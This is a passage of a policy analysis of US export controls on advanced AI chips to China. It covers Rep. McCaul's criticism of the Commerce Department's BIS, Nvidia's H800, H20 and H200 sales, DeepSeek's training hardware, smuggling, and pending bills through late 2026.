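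In January 2023, McCaul told Raimondo that a principal objective was to decide whether Commerce should continue to run export controls. Defense News reported that his staff were considering moving them to the Pentagon or another department. The review called for "major reforming", but its list of recommendations does not include moving BIS out of Commerce.

Some of the proposals advanced in Congress. McCaul's committee unanimously approved several export control bills on December 13, 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. In 2025 President Trump signed a law that requires Commerce to report every year on licences and end-use checks for listed companies, much as the review had recommended. The committee could already request this information, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing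 Information to Congress*, but the law requires Commerce to provide it without a request.

### Inspections and penalties

After approving a licence, BIS must also check whether the buyer keeps to its terms, but it could rarely do so in China. Between 2016 and 2021, American officials made an average of 55 checks a year there, against roughly 4,000 active licences. Under a 2004 agreement, they had to request a visit within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in other countries, and the Chinese government could refuse. The review recommended that Commerce renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports further.

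Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, had also tried to pressure China by introducing the 60-day deadline for checks on October 7, 2022. McCaul and Gallagher later accused BIS of making exceptions to it. After the deadline was introduced, China allowed more visits, and BIS said it had taken the 27 entities off the Unverified List because it had completed checks on them. That is a reasonable answer to McCaul's complaint about the removals if the checks were reliable. McCaul doubted that they were, and in his July 2022 questions he had argued that China could prepare a site before a visit it had approved in advance.

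The two sides also disagreed about penalties. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, $300 million for selling to Huawei without licences. The review objected that the fine was only a fraction of Seagate's sales to Huawei, which exceeded $1 billion. BIS called the fine the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history and more than twice Seagate's estimated profit from the sales. Profit is the better comparison, because a company gains only what remains after its costs. Even so, a fine of twice the profit may not deter a company that thinks it has a less than even chance of getting caught.

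### Who should pay for enforcement?

On December 2, 2023, Raimondo asked for more money for BIS, saying its $200 million budget was about the cost of a few fighter jets. McCaul, Gallagher and Elise Stefanik, a member of the House Republican leadership, replied four days later that Commerce must first make "necessary reforms". In *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls* (2023), which the House select committee on China published, they argued that revoking Huawei's licences or cutting SMIC off from American technology was "not a matter of money, but political will".

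The next day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) said the agency lacked staff and resources. The review proposed that BIS charge fees on certain licences to fund enforcement.

These positions can be consistent. BIS can revoke a licence without hiring anyone, so it was fair to say that the agency did not need a larger budget for the steps in the joint statement. Exporters, rather than taxpayers, would also pay the fees. But BIS does need money to investigate smuggling, replace an outdated licensing system and hire Chinese speakers, so Congress would delay work that McCaul wanted done if it withheld that money.

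A fee on licence applications could raise a useful sum. In 2022 Congress gave BIS an extra $22.1 million for work connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. BIS received about 6,250 applications for China in 2021, so charging roughly $3,500 for each would have raised the same amount. Exporters could easily have afforded it, because the approved licences involving listed Chinese entities were worth an average of $127 million. But McCaul also wanted BIS to refuse most of these applications. Companies would soon stop submitting them, and the money for enforcement would shrink.

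### Named companies or whole technologies?

McCaul also objected that companies could get around the Entity List by changing their structure. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a state-led group in November 2020, and Honor could then buy American technology that Huawei could not. In July 2022 McCaul asked Estevez why BIS concentrated on particular companies, and whether countrywide controls would be easier to enforce. The October 2022 rule applied countrywide controls to advanced chips. McCaul raised the subject with Estevez again at a March 2024 hearing and suggested controlling whole sectors.

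The Bureau of Industry and Security largely came to agree with him on this point. In July 2024 it described countrywide controls as "more durable and effective" than a focus on particular companies alone. But it still rejected the broad denials in McCaul's review, and said that controls should restrict trade only as far as security or foreign policy required.

SMIC's case shows that even a countrywide control can depend on what a buyer does with its purchases. BIS reviews applications involving SMIC under the limits that apply to advanced chipmaking throughout China, so the company can still obtain some equipment for older chips. In his July 2022 questions, McCaul cited an estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of chipmaking tools can also be used for the next generation of chips. BIS therefore has to know which chips SMIC makes with its equipment. McCaul demanded in a letter that BIS verify SMIC's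 compliance, but under the 2004 agreement American inspectors could enter a SMIC factory only with China's consent.

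## Did later events bear out his warnings about workarounds?

McCaul and Gallagher demanded an end to workarounds in October 2023, after Nvidia had been selling the H800 in China for about seven months. The consequences of those sales became widely known after December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous use. It later disclosed that it had used 512 H800s to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

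### DeepSeek and the H800

DeepSeek could have acquired these chips in 2023 without anyone breaking the rules. The version it used, a module for dense servers, scores about 15,800 for computing speed, more than three times the limit in the October 2022 rule. It fell outside the controls only because of its slower link.

That link did hinder DeepSeek. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. The sub-networks sit on different chips, so the chips must exchange data constantly. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled calculations and transfers to run at the same time, and sent each piece of text to at most four servers. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, for communication, though they would have needed to reserve some on an unmodified H100 too.

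On January 28, 2026, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek. According to MeriTalk, he wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, and that the two companies had adjusted algorithms, software and hardware together to get more out of the H800. He also said the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. But he acknowledged that DeepSeek had not been on any American blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary customer.

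The gap in the first rule therefore mattered, but covering the H800 from the start might not have stopped DeepSeek. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the rule. On paper, these had about 50 per cent more 16-bit computing speed than 2,048 H800s. But DeepSeek did much of V3's training in an 8-bit format, which the A100 does not support and the H800 runs at twice its 16-bit speed. Without H800s, DeepSeek would probably have needed more time and money, but it might still have built a similar model.

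### The H20

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia replaced the H800 with the H20, whose computing speed was just below the new thresholds. In her December 2023 speech asking for a larger BIS budget, Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the chip enabled AI work in China, she would control it "the very next day".

BIS did not restrict the H20 during the rest of Biden's term. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2025, more than eleven times the quarterly sales it had said in 2022 were at risk.

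On April 9, 2025, the second Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials were again testing interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had removed from the thresholds 18 months earlier, and were also testing memory bandwidth.

The administration reversed the restriction in July, after about three months. In August BIS approved sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also notes that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that federal law bars BIS from charging for licences. Congress would have to change that law before BIS could charge the licence fees proposed in McCaul's 90-day review. Chinese officials then raised security concerns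 about the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

McCaul was right to ask for "continued vigilance" when the second rule came out. Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence for about 17 months after announcing it, longer than it had been able to sell the A800. But the second rule had narrowed the gap in the controls, because a Chinese buyer needed more than six H20s to match the computing speed of one H800 module.

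### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Nvidia sells the same chip to American customers. It scores about 15,800 for computing speed, so the October 2023 rule had put it under a presumption of denial.

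In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, 2026, BIS changed how officials review applications but did not raise the threshold. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The exporter must certify that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American customers and will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

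A licensed sale of this kind differs from the sale of a chip designed to avoid a threshold. Nvidia needed no permission to ship the A800 or, at first, the H20, and BIS did not review the buyers. To ship an H200, Nvidia has to name the buyer and the quantity, and officials can refuse. Nvidia also cannot design a new chip to fit the January limits, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States. But China gets a much better chip, and better drafting would not have prevented this because the U.S. government chose to allow the sale.

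The H200 decision bore out McCaul's early warning about lax licensing, which had looked misplaced while BIS was granting Nvidia no licences.

David Feith (2026), a former official in both Trump administrations, told a Senate committee that China had received no H200s by April 2026, perhaps partly because Chinese officials resisted them. Wang and LaMattina report in *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed in July that a limited number were shipping. The telecoms company ZTE was among the approved buyers.

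In November, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who succeeded McCaul as chairman, released licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips. According to the records, companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, including some for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). The approved chips may not all have been shipped. Mast obtained the records under the Export Control Reform Act, as McCaul had tried to do in 2022.

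Smugglers can get chips into China without a redesign or a licence. Feith cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. The lowest is about 140 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. Jensen Huang told two House committees in December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to KPRC AM 950. This evidence supports McCaul's complaint about weak enforcement more than his complaint about loopholes.

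### The rest of the October 2023 letter

McCaul and Gallagher had also asked for blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, but neither administration appears to have imposed them. BIS took smaller steps. In May 2024 it revoked some licences for sales to Huawei, and a year later it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate American controls. But experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say Huawei made Ascend chips at Chinese factories that BIS knew about and did not put on the Entity List. In 2025 BIS also extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but according to Feith, the administration shelved that rule after China threatened to retaliate. Listed companies can therefore still buy through subsidiaries, much as McCaul had complained.

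In its last days, the Biden administration met the demand to control cloud computing by restricting remote access to advanced chips as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI exports. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025 and did not replace the cloud provision. Dropping the Diffusion Rule apparently also reopened a route that the October 2023 rule had closed. Feith says foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, called Blackwell, until BIS stated on May 31, 2026 that such sales need a licence.

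The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting chips in overseas data centres. It was one of at least four chip export bills that lawmakers were promoting in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad before Washington could act.

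McCaul and Gallagher's demand about the 60-day deadline for end-use checks needed no new law, because BIS had set the deadline itself, but BIS does not appear to have tightened it. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised BIS for adding no Chinese company to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. If he was right, BIS added no Chinese company to the list over an unfinished check in those nine months. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Commerce did restrict seven Asian firms that autumn, as federal investigators examined whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips.

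The other bills go beyond what the two men asked for in 2023:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips as it reviews arms sales. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on January 21, 2026 would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).
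- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to track the location of advanced chips.
- **The MATCH Act** would press allies to restrict chipmaking tools as the United States does.

Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that in November a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill included location checks and a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips to countries of concern.

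### Would refusing the sales help Huawei?

Nvidia and Trump administration officials argue that selling chips to China makes the United States safer, because Chinese companies then rely on American technology instead of Huawei's (Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025)). Chinese developers write much of their software for Nvidia's chips and programming tools, and switching would be expensive. Each sale also deprives Huawei of revenue and experience it needs to improve its own chips. If Washington blocks the sales, those developers will have to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei may eventually sell a mature alternative to the rest of the world. If this is right, the H20 was a good compromise, because it kept Chinese buyers on American technology that was well behind the best available.

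Officials who approved the H200 also thought Huawei was catching up. A letter from Moolenaar, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), quotes press reports that they believed Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system, and that Huawei might make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

China's behaviour gives the argument some support. In January 2026 customs officers said that H200s were not permitted into the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only if absolutely necessary, according to Nextgov. This suggests they thought Nvidia's sales harmed Huawei. But their resistance also shows that Washington has little control over whether China depends on American chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the administration's reasoning a "fantasy". In written testimony,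 Pottinger (2026) noted that China had set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, the month Trump approved the H200.

The evidence on Chinese output is harder to reconcile with the argument. In his letter, Moolenaar points out that CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia system it matches. He also cites an analysis by the research firm TechInsights that found key parts of the 910C came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. Huawei was still relying on foreign factories, which also weakens McCaul's warning that SMIC might soon make more than a million Ascend chips.

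Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 Huawei would produce computing power equal to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, while American production would equal about 6.9 million. Both Feith and the institute favour export controls, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also complained publicly of a shortage of advanced chips.

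If Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, it will not sell many more when Nvidia leaves the market. BIS's approvals could add more computing power than Huawei does. A B300 is as fast as roughly two and a half to four H200s, depending on the number format. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 220,000 to 350,000 B300s, well above the highest estimate for Huawei. Some of the approved chips may be weaker than H200s, and China may not accept them all.

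The case for selling chips to China would grow stronger if SMIC learned to make advanced chips in quantity, because Huawei could then supply the developers whom US export rules had cut off. How long that takes depends largely on whether SMIC can buy foreign chipmaking tools.

### McCaul and a Republican administration

McCaul spoke about selling "military-grade AI technology" at a hearing on January 14, 2026, the day after the administration released the H200 rule. He added that China steals American intellectual property "but we don't have to sell it to them". A Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld cited him among the Republicans who raised concerns without explicitly condemning the new policy. A week after the hearing, his committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, but press accounts do not record how he voted.

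In April McCaul promoted his own bill, which his office described in *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). The bill would enforce a presumption of denial for sensitive technology, turn is-informed letters into public rules and give other departments a formal role in those decisions. These aims match his complaints from 2022 and 2023, but he did not mention that BIS had dropped the presumption of denial for the H200 three months earlier.

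McCaul criticised the Biden administration, saying it had "naively acted on trust" when it asked allies to restrict chipmaking tools. This criticism is hard to reconcile with his 90-day review, which recommended more agreements like the one Biden's officials had reached with Japan and the Netherlands.

By December, McCaul was openly criticising Trump. He made his "borderline treason" remark about Nvidia after a closed-door briefing with Huang, and asked how much damage "tens of billions of dollars" of chip sales had done. KPRC AM 950 reported that he also called Trump's intervention to reinstate Huang, after Nvidia's board removed him, a "national security risk". According to ChinaTechNews, he said in a *Face the Nation* interview that he had warned against the administration's decision a year earlier to license Nvidia and AMD sales. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) dates the interview to December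 3, with part of it broadcast on December 6.

He also said that his ENFORCE Act, which had failed to pass the Senate, would have stopped much of what had happened. That is doubtful, because the version he introduced in 2024 would mainly have given BIS power over exports of AI systems such as models, and BIS could already refuse licences for chips.

McCaul applied the same principle to both administrations but put much less public pressure on Trump's until late 2026. Within months of the first rule under Biden, he had set deadlines for records and threatened to use compulsory powers. The difference is partly because he stopped being chairman in January 2025 and could no longer demand licence files himself. Fear of losing his seat is a less likely explanation, because he had announced in September 2025 that he would not run again. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who joined him in the interview,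 said that their party's heavy losses in the November elections had made Republicans reconsider how they dealt with the administration. McCaul agreed with the host, Margaret Brennan, that enforcement of any new law would still depend on the president.
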